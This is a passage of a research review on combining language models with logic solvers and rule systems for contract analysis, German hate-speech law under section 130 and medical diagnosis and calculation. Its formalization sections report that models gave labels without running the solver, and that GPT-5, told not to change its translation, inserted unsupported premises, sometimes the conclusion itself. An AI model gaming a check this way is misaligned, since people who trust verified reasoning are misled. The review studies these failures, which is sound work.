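Wang and colleagues identify three kinds of failure, and they call one of the more common ones scope laundering. The prompt told the model to classify each example by running the solver on its translation. Often the model gave a label such as "entailment" without running the code, and when the researchers ran it, the solver's result was neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. Someone who saw formulas followed by the word "entailment" would naturally assume that the label came from the formulas.

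These rates probably understate the problem because they include only disagreements with the solver. A model can also reach the solver's answer by informal reasoning, just as a surrogate can match a lending model's outputs while using different factors.

In the second failure, which the paper calls implicit constraint blindness, the solver finds the right answer and the model misses it, because the formulas contain a constraint that is easy to overlook. Suppose a translation contains

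$$\lnot \exists d\ (\text{Disclosure}(d) \land \lnot \text{Consent}(d))$$

This means that every disclosure has consent. Although it seems to be about whether something exists, it applies to every disclosure, and a model may fail to apply it to the one in question. This failure was much rarer, ranging from 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude.

The third failure is faulty code. To use the solver, a model must turn its formulas into a Python program. Common mistakes included type errors, such as putting a document where the program requires a person, and variables used outside the formula that defines them. Llama often mixed Python with the solver's input language. The researchers sent each broken program back to the model with the error message up to three times before recording it as invalid.

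They also rejected programs with contradictory premises. No situation satisfies such premises, so both tests would succeed and every statement would count as both entailed and contradicted. All of Claude's programs eventually passed these checks, which the researchers attribute to Claude having seen more code of this kind in training.

### Do accuracy and faithfulness really conflict?

Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models gain accuracy by relying on unverified assumptions, while the solver is faithful to the logic and so returns more neutral labels. The choice of labels undermines this explanation, because the correct labels already follow the solver's own definition of entailment. A solver with a perfect translation would therefore get every correctly labelled example right. If it returns neutral for a statement that strictly follows, the translation must have lost something.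 An assumption that the clause does not support should lower a model's score, because the strict label for such a case is neutral.

Part of the solver's apparent loss in accuracy comes from invalid programs. The published error rates for DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen are consistent only if each invalid program counts as a wrong answer. Without those examples, the solver would be right about 59% of the time for DeepSeek, 64% for GPT-OSS and 57% for Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 65.3% when it reasoned over the logic itself, so the gap between its own reasoning and the solver almost disappears. The gap shrinks from 19 points to about 5 for DeepSeek, and from 21 to about 12 for Qwen. This comparison is rough, since the examples with invalid programs may also be the hardest.

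The figures for Claude also appear inconsistent. The paper reports no invalid programs and a solver error rate of 25.5%, but the wrong labels it lists add up to only 12%. If 12% is the true error rate, the solver was right on 88% of examples and was more accurate than Claude's own reasoning. The apparent trade-off would then be reversed for Claude, which wrote the best translations.

The remaining advantage of informal reasoning probably comes from repairing bad translations. If a translation contains both "Recipient" and "ReceivingParty", a language model can infer from the names that both refer to the same company, whereas the solver treats them as unrelated symbols. The model's answer is then more accurate than the solver's but less faithful to the formulas. A better translation would give the solver the same information and leave a record of it.

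The solver also doesn't check whether the formulas match the text. With Qwen's translations, it labelled 12.6% of all examples as entailed when they were neutral. The solver cannot add assumptions, so most of these errors presumably came from ones the model had written into the translation. In one example, a clause requires either party to return materials on request. The model added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the contract, none of which appear in the clause. A proof based on those rules would be valid but wouldn't show what this contract entails.

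### Checking a translation by translating it back

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, show why some translation errors are hard to catch. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic puzzles in one step and prove the conclusion in another, with instructions not to change the translation. GPT-5 added unsupported premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of those it added the conclusion itself. A program can catch these additions by comparing the two steps. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first step. Both steps then agreed, so comparing them would not reveal the error. In one puzzle, it translated a premise about winning at a place as one about winning at an event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem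 trivial.

A round-trip check is meant to catch such errors without a correct translation to compare against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested it on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. Z3 checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, a model judges which step went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times.

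Claude Opus 4.6 passed this check on 44.7% of the traffic rules before repair and 85.3% after. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 61.3% to 82.7%, or to 90.7% when Claude chose the step to repair. But these gains overstate how much the translations improved. In 55% of Claude's diagnoses on the traffic rules, the faulty step was the second translation into logic. Repairing that step makes the check pass without changing the original translation.

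One of the researchers also compared 25 of Claude's translations with the original rules, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. A pass is therefore somewhat reassuring, while most failures in this small sample were false alarms. The check also cannot detect an error that is carried through every step. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version and the second translation will lack it too.

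Other evidence is less favourable to round-trip checks. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) took correct translations and changed one detail in each, such as reversing an implication. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of altered ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. A round-trip check with small models scored between 49.9% and 56.2% on three datasets. One of the same models scored 74.4% to 96.5% when it compared the sentence directly with the formula. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a similar result for mathematical statements, where the round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85.

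Clark and Katz's own method uses a hand-built grammar of English instead of a second model. The grammar produces the possible logical readings of a sentence, and Z3 checks whether the model's formula matches any of them. If the grammar cannot analyse the sentence fully, the system abstains. In the test with altered formulas, it made no mistakes. When the researchers used it to screen whole reasoning problems, every answer it let through was correct, but it let through only 25.5% to 70.2%, because a single uncertain sentence blocks the whole problem. These sentences were artificial and much simpler than contract clauses, which would probably cause more abstentions.

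### Making the missing assumptions visible

A faithful translation still omits anything the contract leaves unstated. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by checking a model's written reasoning one step at a time. It translates each step into logic and uses Z3 to test whether the step follows from what came before. If it does not, a model proposes the missing premise and labels it as coming from the source text or from common sense. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", the system adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

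On SARA's tax questions, 15.2% of the reasoning chains passed this check. The final answer was right in 87.0% of those, compared with 80.0% of all chains. When the system could not add premises, only 0.6% passed, which suggests that ordinary reasoning about legal text rarely includes every premise it needs. A pass means that the conclusion follows from the listed premises, but someone still has to decide whether those premises are acceptable. Feng and colleagues used another language model to judge them, and it accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises on the tax questions.

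Wang and Gilpin propose that when the solver returns neutral, the system should find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result, and ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context supplies them. For the clause about permitted use, the lawyer would check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. If it does, the lawyer confirms the assumption and the solver can complete the proof. Otherwise, the label stays neutral.

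They have not yet reported testing this with lawyers, and its value depends on how many questions it produces. In the relabelled data, 295 of 500 labels are neutral. At that rate, a lawyer would get about three questions for every five statements, plus any that faulty translations cause. Some of the questions would be pointless, because the neutral label also covers statements unrelated to the clause.

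## Online hate speech: a legal decision tree with a model answering each question

A social media platform has to judge thousands of posts a day, too many to ask a lawyer about each missing assumption, as one might for a contract. Criminal law also uses terms such as "public peace" that no translation into logic can settle. In Rulemapping, a method for such cases, a legal expert draws an offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions, a language model answers the questions at the ends of the branches, and ordinary software combines the answers. German courts, law firms and public agencies have used an older version without language models for more than twenty years. Von Cossel (2026) tested the newer version on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred.

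### Drawing the offence as a tree

Section 130(1) has two variants, and both require that the act could disturb the public peace. The first covers inciting hatred against certain groups or calling for violent or arbitrary measures against them. The second covers attacking human dignity, for example by maliciously defaming such a group. Either is punishable by three months to five years in prison.

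To draw the first variant, the expert starts with the question of whether a post is punishable and splits it into smaller questions, until each concerns a single term in the statute. These final questions are the leaves of the tree. Above them are nodes that combine answers. An AND node is true only if everything below it is true, while an OR node needs just one true answer. Von Cossel's example has six leaves:

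$$\text{punishable} = (H \lor V) \land D \land (G \lor S \lor I)$$

The symbol ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND. H stands for "incites hatred", V for "calls for violent or arbitrary measures" and D for "suited to disturbing the public peace". The target can be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group (G), a section of the population (S), or an individual attacked for belonging to one of these (I). The experiment used a slightly more detailed tree.

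Experts build the tree in a visual editor, so they don't have to learn a notation such as Prolog or SWRL. This eases the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck that held back early legal programs, although building the tree still requires legal knowledge.

### What happens at a leaf

The expert decides for each leaf whether it needs a language model. Ordinary software can, for example, work out from two dates whether a limitation period has expired. But posts are free text and the terms of section 130 are open to interpretation, so in this study a model answered the question at every leaf. Each prompt contains one question and a short legal note, which the expert has condensed from court decisions and the section-by-section commentaries that German judges consult. The model must answer yes or no, and software checks the form of the answer before passing it up the tree. If a court later changes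 the threshold for disturbing the public peace, the expert rewrites only the note for that question.

Some questions in the tree require much more judgment than others. The list of protected groups is fairly definite, but the boundaries of "section of the population" are unclear. Deciding whether a post incites hatred can even require weighing the dignity of the people it attacks against the writer's freedom of expression. The model does this weighing, and the tree determines only what follows from its answer.

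### A call for violence that is not punishable

One post in the test data uses a slang word for ethnic Germans, calls them subhuman and says they should be wiped out and replaced. It clearly calls for violence, so V is true. Germans are a national group, so G is true. They also count as a section of the population because they make up only about 90% of the country's residents.

The charge fails on D. Following a legal commentary, von Cossel argues that a demographic majority does not face the realistic threat of exclusion that this element requires. The three parts of the tree then give

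$$\text{true} \land \text{false} \land \text{true} = \text{false}$$

and the post is not punishable under this variant. Many readers would find that surprising, and von Cossel describes the case as contested. A lawyer who disagrees can at least see that the argument is about the public peace and nothing else.

### Six models, three methods

The posts come from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022). Volunteers invented 157 of the 1,000 German posts, and the rest came from sources including court cases, web searches and an earlier collection of offensive tweets. Two paid laypeople answered a series of questions about each post, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a label. Von Cossel used the 868 posts on which the two laypeople agreed. A second test used 102 posts that a legal expert had checked, only 9 of which were punishable.

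The experiment compared the tree with two kinds of prompt. The long prompt contains the same legal material as the tree, an explanation of how the elements combine, and an instruction to work through them in the style of a German legal opinion before giving a verdict. The short prompt contains only the question of whether the post is punishable under section 130(1).

Accuracy is a poor measure here because few posts are punishable. A system that always answered "no" would be right on about 91% of the 868 posts. The table therefore gives precision (the share of flagged posts that are punishable), followed by recall (the share of punishable posts that the system flags).

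| Model | Tree | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86; 0.89 | 0.49; 0.69 | 0.35; 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83; 0.84 | 0.34; 0.99 | 0.37; 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80; 0.82 | 0.36; 1.00 | 0.34; 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48; 0.91 | 0.37; 0.93 | 0.28; 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.75; 0.50 | 0.37; 0.94 | 0.34; 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73; 0.14 | 0.29; 1.00 | 0.33; 0.97 |

These scores imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were labelled "punishable". With the tree, Mistral Large found about 70 of them and wrongly flagged a dozen other posts. With the long prompt, it found about 55 and wrongly flagged nearly 60. With the short prompt, it found about 70 and wrongly flagged about 130. A platform that deleted every flagged post would also remove the lawful posts flagged by mistake.

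The paper's abstract gives a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89 "across diverse LLMs", but those ranges cover only the top three rows. With the tree, DeepSeek V3 still flagged more lawful posts than punishable ones, and GPT-OSS-120B missed half of the punishable posts.

GPT-5 mini did far worse. It found all 80 punishable posts with the long prompt but only about 11 with the tree, so for each post it missed, it must have answered "no" in at least one required part of the tree. Its accuracy was still 92%. Von Cossel attributes the failure to calibration, meaning that the model's threshold for answering "yes" was too high, but does not report which leaves caused it. The expert had built and tested the tree with GPT-4o. The tree also worked well with Mistral Large but not with GPT-5 mini, so anyone who replaces the model in a working tree needs to test the whole system again.

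### Why the same rules in a prompt had less effect

Nothing forces a model to follow the logic in the long prompt. It can write that a post is unlikely to disturb the public peace and still conclude that the post is punishable, much as models labelled contract clauses without following their own formulas. The decision tree prevents this because software computes the verdict from the model's answers.

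Von Cossel also blames what he calls scope drift, in which a model treats offensive content as illegal. Most of the prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes only because a post mentioned it. Denial is an offence under section 130(3), but the task covered only section 130(1). A model has less opportunity to make this mistake when it answers a leaf question, such as whether a post calls for violence.

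Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems*, found such drift in two older models. They asked the models whether posts were criminal under different sections of the code, giving only the section number. Some sections had nothing to do with hate speech and others, such as section 1000, do not exist, so the right answer for these was always "no". Yet Command R+, a model from Cohere, agreed with experts' judgments about section 130 more when the prompt named a wrong section (a kappa of 0.40 to 0.52, where 0 is chance) than when it named section 130 itself (0.32). The model was apparently reacting to how hateful the posts were. When the prompt included the text of the wrong section, agreement fell almost to zero, as it should.

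However, dividing the question into parts does not solve the problem by itself. Ludwig and colleagues also had four models judge the target and the conduct separately, then combined the answers by a fixed rule. All four models agreed with experts less than when the prompt only named section 130. Adding the courts' definitions to each question raised agreement, but for three of the models it was still lower than with the simplest prompt.

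Von Cossel's better results could come from stronger models, the wording of the legal notes or the extra requirement about the public peace. The expert also refined the tree on about 50 practice posts, and the paper describes no similar tuning of the long prompt. A fairer comparison would tune both and add a version in which the model answers the question at each leaf separately and then gives the verdict itself, as in the hearsay experiments. This would show how much of the gain comes from the software that combines the answers.

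### How one wrong answer spreads

One mistaken "no" can defeat a valid charge, just as a single correct "no" defeated the charge in the boundary case. Mistakes compound across several required answers, as they did in the citizenship example, but an OR node can still give the right result when one of its answers is wrong.

If a punishable post calls for violence against a religious group and the model wrongly answers "no" to the question about the public peace, the system clears the post. A wrong "no" about the religious group may not change the result, because the model can still find that the target is a section of the population. A wrong "yes" is enough to satisfy an OR node, but the system still won't flag the post unless it finds that the other requirements are met. Adding requirements to the tree therefore makes the system less likely to flag a post, while adding alternatives makes it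 more likely.

A decision tree does not always raise precision. When Zufall and colleagues trained BERT to label posts directly, it reached a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. When they used a tree to combine separate BERT classifiers for the target and the conduct, precision fell to 0.41 and recall rose to 0.43, so the tree found more punishable posts but also raised more false alarms.

Von Cossel proposes screening posts with the short prompt first, checking the flagged posts with the tree, and having an expert review the result. This would reduce the work considerably, but the expert would not see punishable posts that the tree wrongly cleared without also sampling the cleared posts. Another proposal is to let leaves return probabilities instead of yes or no. A doubtful answer would then count for less, but the verdict would be harder to interpret, as with the soft rules for text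 classification.

### Doubts about the labels

The rule that Zufall and colleagues used to compute their labels is a small decision tree. It implements the minimum standard that EU law sets for all member states, which differs from section 130(1) in several ways. It leaves out the public peace element because EU law makes it optional. Under this rule, the post about ethnic Germans would probably be punishable, so a system that followed von Cossel's analysis would be marked wrong on it. The EU standard also does not protect refugees as such, whereas German law can protect them as a section of the population. A model that correctly flagged incitement against refugees under German law could therefore be scored as a false positive.

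It is unclear how many posts this affects. Zufall and colleagues found about 4% of posts punishable, or roughly 40 of the 1,000, while von Cossel's scores imply about twice as many in a smaller set. He evidently combined the laypeople's answers differently. The tree and the prompts were scored against the same labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference in precision, but the exact figures are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

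Incitement to hatred, the most open-textured question in the tree, was also the least well tested. In the version of the data that Zufall and colleagues used for training, only 14 posts incited hatred, so the overall scores mostly reflect how well models recognise calls for violence, which is the easier question. The two laypeople had a kappa of 0.56 on inciting violence and 0.11 on inciting hatred. The two models that Ludwig and colleagues examined on this point never exceeded 0.05 agreement with experts on hatred, whereas one of them reached 0.68 on violence.

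The main test included only posts on which the laypeople agreed, which excluded 132 posts, presumably among the hardest. The expert sample includes such posts, and precision there was lower, at 0.62 for GPT-4o with the tree and 0.53 for Mistral Large. Both models found 8 of the 9 punishable posts, but with so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The evidence on false alarms is firmer because 93 of the posts were not punishable. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5 of them with the tree and 22 with the long prompt.

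Some of the posts have better labels. Zufall and colleagues asked German public prosecutors to judge only the invented posts, because a punishable real post would have obliged them to open an investigation. Ludwig and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 among experts for 150 of these posts, which are public. Laypeople who answered step-by-step questions reached 0.48, and those who had only the statute reached 0.31. Running the tree on these posts would show how often its results match the prosecutors' judgments under section 130.

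### Expert time and commercial interests

A legal researcher with experience in formal rules, but no special knowledge of section 130, built the tree in about a working day, spending three hours on the first version and four to five on refining it. That is little time for an offence that a platform has to assess every day. But the tree covers only one subsection of one country's code, and a platform would need others for threats, defamation and Holocaust denial, as well as for the laws of other countries.

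A project by the Technical University of Munich and the Rulemapping Group, described in TUM Legal Tech's *ARUM*, is investigating whether language models can take over part of drafting these decision trees. In *xList-Hate* (2026), a model answers a checklist of questions about a post, and a program learns from labelled examples a tree that combines the answers, so nobody has to draft one by hand. The learned tree is also readable, but it reflects how annotators labelled posts, whereas a court would want to know how the decision follows from the statute.

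Von Cossel is affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law and with the Rulemapping Group, the company that sells the method. According to SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, investors are funding the company's expansion. These ties give readers reason to look closely at choices that favour the tree, such as the practice posts. He has published every classification, so others can check the scores, but repeating the experiment is harder because the software is proprietary and most of the posts are not public.

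The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may follow a long prompt more reliably, which would shrink the tree's advantage, or they may answer the questions at the tree's leaves better, which would preserve it. In September, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a paper on detecting criminal defamation in German posts, still described current systems as only partly able to apply the thresholds of criminal law. The studies it cites for this are from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show how well the latest models would do.

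### What the writer of a removed post would learn

Suppose someone quotes a call to attack a religious group in order to condemn it, and the platform removes the post as incitement to hatred. Given only the verdict, the writer can't tell whether the system misunderstood the target, the quotation or the law. The tree would show a "yes" for "calls for violent measures", and the writer could reply that they were quoting someone else. If a reviewer agrees and changes that answer to "no", the software clears the post, provided the answer for "incites hatred" is also "no".

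The tree also shows which objections would not change the decision. If the system has classified the target as both a religious group and a section of the population, disproving only one classification is not enough to change it. If the platform discloses the legal note behind each answer, the writer can also argue that the note misstates the law.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post. Users who disagree can take the dispute to a certified settlement body outside the courts (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). There are nine such bodies in eight member states, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Von Cossel sees them as likely users of Rulemapping. A decision tree could save them time by narrowing a dispute to one or two leaves.

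The writer would still not learn why the model answered "yes" at a leaf. The evidence tier is missing because the answers do not include the words the model relied on. The system could ask the model for a quotation and a justification, but these would have the same weaknesses as other self-explanations. For a leaf such as "suited to disturbing the public peace", the writer would see the definition and the answer, but not most of the legal judgment that connects them. Platforms also remove many posts for breaking their own rules, and a tree of section 130 cannot explain those removals.

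## Medical diagnosis and calculation: uncertain rules and checked steps

Whether a post breaks a criminal statute is a yes-or-no question, but a doctor has to choose among many illnesses that share symptoms, and the symptoms vary in degree. Sadowski and Chudziak's yes-or-no rules did badly on respiratory infections for this reason. In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead give each finding a value between 0 and 1 and use rules to rank the possible diagnoses.

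The main example is a 58-year-old smoker who has had chest heaviness on and off for ten days, usually after climbing stairs. It eases with rest, and he is mildly breathless on exertion. His troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal. A language model extracts findings such as exertional chest pain and smoking from the clinical note, and a second pass removes any that the note does not support. The system then applies its rules and gives a score of 0.72 to stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on with effort because the heart's arteries are narrowed. Non-cardiac pain scores 0.18 and a heart attack 0.10.

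The rules come from guidelines, textbooks and clinical notes. According to the paper's description of the method, the model proposes rules, scores them and keeps those above a threshold. But the paper's list of limitations describes the rules as manually curated, so it is unclear how many the model wrote.

### Turning "mild" into a number

The values are truth values, as in the soft (or fuzzy) logic used for text classification. A truth value of 0.6 for "breathless" means the patient is somewhat breathless, while a probability of 0.6 would mean he may not be breathless at all. The model sets the value based on words such as "mild" or "severe", how often the symptom occurs and where it appears in the note.

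The system adjusts this value by searching about 100,000 earlier cases for similar patients. Two people who describe their breathlessness in the same words can get different values if they resemble different earlier patients. A physician can confirm from the note that a patient is breathless, but has no reference for checking a value such as 0.6.

### Two findings and a diagnosis

To combine the findings in a rule, the system uses a t-norm, the general term for a soft AND. Multiplying the values is one t-norm and taking the smallest is another; Fan and colleagues do not name theirs. A rule counts only if the result, its strength, is above 0.4. For each diagnosis, the system takes the strength ρ of the strongest rule and multiplies it by π, the prevalence of the disease among people of the same age, sex and region:

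$$P(d_j) = \frac{\rho_j \pi_j}{\sum_k \rho_k \pi_k}$$

Suppose a rule for angina requires chest heaviness, with a value of 0.8, and breathlessness, with a value of 0.6. Multiplication gives a strength of 0.48, which is above the cut-off. Suppose also that a rule for muscle strain has a strength of 0.6, and that 10% of similar patients have angina and 4% have a strain. The probability of angina is then

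$$\frac{0.48 \times 0.10}{0.48 \times 0.10 + 0.60 \times 0.04} = \frac{0.048}{0.072} \approx 67\%$$

Taking the smaller value instead would give angina a strength of 0.6 and a probability of 71%. The choice of method matters more near the cut-off. If the model had rated the breathlessness at 0.45, multiplication would give 0.36 and remove angina from the list, while taking the smaller value would keep it at 65%. A small difference in how the model rates "mild" could therefore remove the most likely diagnosis.

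Strong evidence can do little to outweigh low prevalence in Fan and colleagues' formula, although they expect such evidence to keep rare but dangerous conditions, such as a tear in the main artery, visible. Every rule that counts has a strength between 0.4 and 1, so the evidence can change the ratio between two diagnoses' probabilities by a factor of 2.5 at most. If a tear matched its rule perfectly but had a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and a rival diagnosis with a prevalence of 5% barely passed the 0.4 cut-off, the tear would get a probability of about 0.5%.

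The published formula for the truth values has a problem too, because it makes all the values in a note add up to 1, so at least one of any three symptoms must have a value of a third or less. A t-norm never gives a result above its smallest input, so a rule that required three graded symptoms could never reach 0.4. The working system presumably rescales the values.

### Corrections from physicians and new cases

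A cardiologist who thinks the man's pain is atypical can lower the weight of "heaviness" with one click. In the paper's example, the score for angina then falls from 0.72 to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of immediate angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Physicians can also add rules and exceptions, and the system keeps every version of the rule base so that they can look up which edit changed a diagnosis. The experiments did not test how well physicians make these corrections.

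The system can also correct itself when it learns the true diagnosis. For this purpose, it scores each disease by adding up the weights that link it to the patient's symptoms. If a wrong disease comes out ahead, the system raises the weights for the right disease and lowers those for the wrong one by

$$\tau = \min\left(C, \frac{\ell}{2n}\right)$$

where n is the number of symptoms, C is a cap and ℓ is how far the right disease falls short of a required lead. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, the right disease scores 0.9, the wrong one scores 1.1 and the required lead is 0.2. The shortfall is 0.4, so each weight moves by 0.1 and the scores become 1.1 and 0.9. However, the diagnostic ranking uses the strongest rule and the prevalence instead of this sum, so an update that fixes the sum may not fix the ranking.

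Another procedure decides whether to link a new symptom to a disease. It counts the patients who have both and those who have the symptom without the disease, adds 1 to each count, and divides the first by the second. For a rare disease, this ratio can be low even when the symptom is a useful sign. Suppose sharp pain on breathing affects 60 of 100 patients with a blood clot in the lung and 300 of 10,000 other patients. The pain is 20 times as common among those with a clot, but the ratio is only 61/301, or about 0.2. A threshold that suits common diseases could exclude this symptom.

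### Does the proof tree record the inference?

The Prolog rule for the man's angina is

```
diagnosis(stable_angina) :-
    symptom(chest_pain),
    trigger(exertion),
    risk(_),
    \+ lab(troponin_elevated).
```

The rule for angina requires chest pain, exertion as the trigger, at least one risk factor and no record of elevated troponin. As in the tax programs, a missing fact can be dangerous. If the model overlooks an elevated result, the last condition still holds, and the program returns a diagnosis of angina instead of a heart attack.

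Prolog can log the facts and rules it uses. But Fan and colleagues have a language model generate the proof tree from a prompt that contains the facts, rule applications and truth values. The tree is therefore the model's account of the inference, and it could leave out a condition or add a reason. Fan and colleagues do not report comparing the trees with Prolog's own steps.

The confidence attached to the tree also comes from a different formula from the one that ranks the diagnoses:

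$$\text{Conf}(H) = \sum_{p} \prod_{i \in p} \tilde{B}_i$$

The formula multiplies the truth values along each path from the diagnosis to a finding, then adds the products. In an ordinary proof tree, heaviness and breathlessness would be on separate branches, so the confidence in the earlier example would be 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. That cannot be a probability, and it matches neither the rule's strength of 0.48 nor the final 67%. If the patient were not breathless at all, the formula would still give 0.8, although the rule requires both findings.

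The plain-language summary of the man's case has a similar problem. In the Prolog program, smoking is the only risk factor, and one risk factor is enough to reach the conclusion. The summary also cites his hypertension and family history, which are true and medically relevant, but the program did not use them. The summary ends by citing "Guideline rule XX", a placeholder where a physician would need a reference.

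It is also unclear whether the rules determine the diagnoses. The method section describes Prolog as producing the list of diagnoses, but elsewhere the paper says that symbolic inference is not the "primary decision mechanism". If Prolog does produce the list, its log would faithfully explain the step from findings to diagnoses. If it doesn't, even a perfect log would show only that the rules permit a diagnosis chosen some other way. Showing physicians the log itself, and using the model only for the wording, would at least remove the doubt about the tree.

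### Diagnostic accuracy

Fan and colleagues used three datasets: computer-generated patient profiles, questions that patients sent to doctors on the website iCliniq, and hospital records from MIMIC-IV. The table shows how often a correct diagnosis came first or appeared among the top five.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, first | System, first | GPT-4o, top five | System, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated profiles | 39.0% | 44.8% | 66.6% | 73.5% |
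| iCliniq, all cases | 48.6% | 42.0% | 79.0% | 71.8% |
| iCliniq, trimmed | 49.9% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | 53.3% | 57.2% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

The system did better than GPT-4o on the generated profiles and the hospital records but worse on patients' own messages. The trimmed version of iCliniq inflates its score, because the researchers removed cases whose diseases were missing from its knowledge base. Real patients can have those diseases, so 42.0% is the more realistic figure. The other baselines, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, ranked a correct diagnosis first less often than GPT-4o did. All three models are from 2024 or 2025, so the results do not show whether the rules would help a current model.

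Truth values helped most with patients' own wording. Adding them to plain yes-or-no rules raised accuracy from 32.6% to 40.6% on iCliniq, but only from 37.4% to 39.8% on the generated profiles. Adding prevalence alone raised accuracy by about four points on both datasets.

GPT-4o, rather than a physician, rated how well the explanations fitted the case, giving averages of 3.20 to 3.67 out of 4. It also marked only 0.65% to 1.28% of the extracted symptoms as wrong, but the system uses GPT-4o to extract them, so the model was checking its own output. A high score for fitting the case also does not measure faithfulness, because the unused hypertension fits the man's case too.

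### Limiting what the model can write

Clinical calculation is a narrower task, because the formula is fixed and the answer is either right or wrong. For example, doctors estimate how well a man's kidneys clear waste from his age in years, his weight in kilograms and the level of creatinine in his blood:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

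For a 60-year-old who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, this gives 80 mL per minute.

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a model add only certain kinds of fact to those from which a solver reasons. The model cannot add conclusions, so only the rules can produce them. This prevents what GPT-5 did in Kim and colleagues' logic puzzles, where it added the conclusion to the premises. When the researchers inserted the answer as a fact in 120 legal cases, the system rejected it every time.

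In the medical version, the model fills in the fields that a calculator needs. Software checks their types and units, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The system makes two attempts, called votes, and gives a checked answer only if they agree. Otherwise it abstains or returns the model's own answer, labelled as unchecked.

Li and colleagues tested this on the 1,100 questions of MedCalc-Bench Verified, which covers 55 calculators.

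| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Lite | One vote | 866 | 103 | 131 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | Two votes | 797 | 61 | 242 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | Two votes, then fallback | 991 | 109 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | One vote | 824 | 88 | 188 |
| DeepSeek | Two votes | 698 | 35 | 367 |
| DeepSeek | Two votes, then fallback | 994 | 106 | 0 |

Requiring a second vote removed 42 of Seed's wrong answers and 69 of its right ones. For DeepSeek, it removed 53 wrong answers and 126 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much time a clinician spends on each abstention.

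With the fallback, both models were right about 90% of the time. When they did the whole calculation themselves with the formula in the prompt, Seed was right 76.2% of the time and DeepSeek 85.5%. Checked answers were right 92.9% of the time for Seed and 95.2% for DeepSeek, while fallback answers, judging from the counts, were right only about 80% of the time for both. Without labels to tell them apart, fallback answers would look as reliable as checked ones.

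### A misread note that passes every check

All 55 calculators give the correct answer when they receive the correct inputs. The 61 wrong answers that Seed's two votes agreed on, and DeepSeek's 35, therefore all came from misread notes.

Suppose the 60-year-old's note also mentions a creatinine level of 2.0 from the month before, and the model extracts that value. The number has the right type and unit, and the program applies the formula correctly, but the result is 40 instead of 80. If the second vote is for the same number, the system labels the answer as checked. A doctor who relied on it might give too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Independent slips would rarely produce the same wrong number twice, so many of the remaining errors are probably ones the model makes every time it reads a given note.

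Li and colleagues warn that a model can misread a clinical note even when every later inference passes verification. They recommend showing the source evidence with each answer, which would let the doctor see the date beside the creatinine level. In a separate test on contracts, but not in the medical test, they had a model check each extracted fact against the document again. For DeepSeek, this check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived two votes, along with 51 right ones.

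### How clinicians respond to explanations

Clinicians often like explanations that include rules. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 71.4% of the clinicians surveyed in Bangladesh preferred explanations that combined fuzzy rules with SHAP values for assessing risk in pregnancy. SHAP values divide the credit for a prediction among inputs such as age and blood pressure.

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) reports how four physicians and four intensive-care nurses responded to a layered display. The first layer showed the system's certainty and warned of unusual inputs. The second gave details, including simplified rules that approximated the model. The physicians found the second layer useful, but the nurses found it too detailed.

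Explanations can also change what clinicians do. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only SHAP values. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right, and the study did not measure accuracy.

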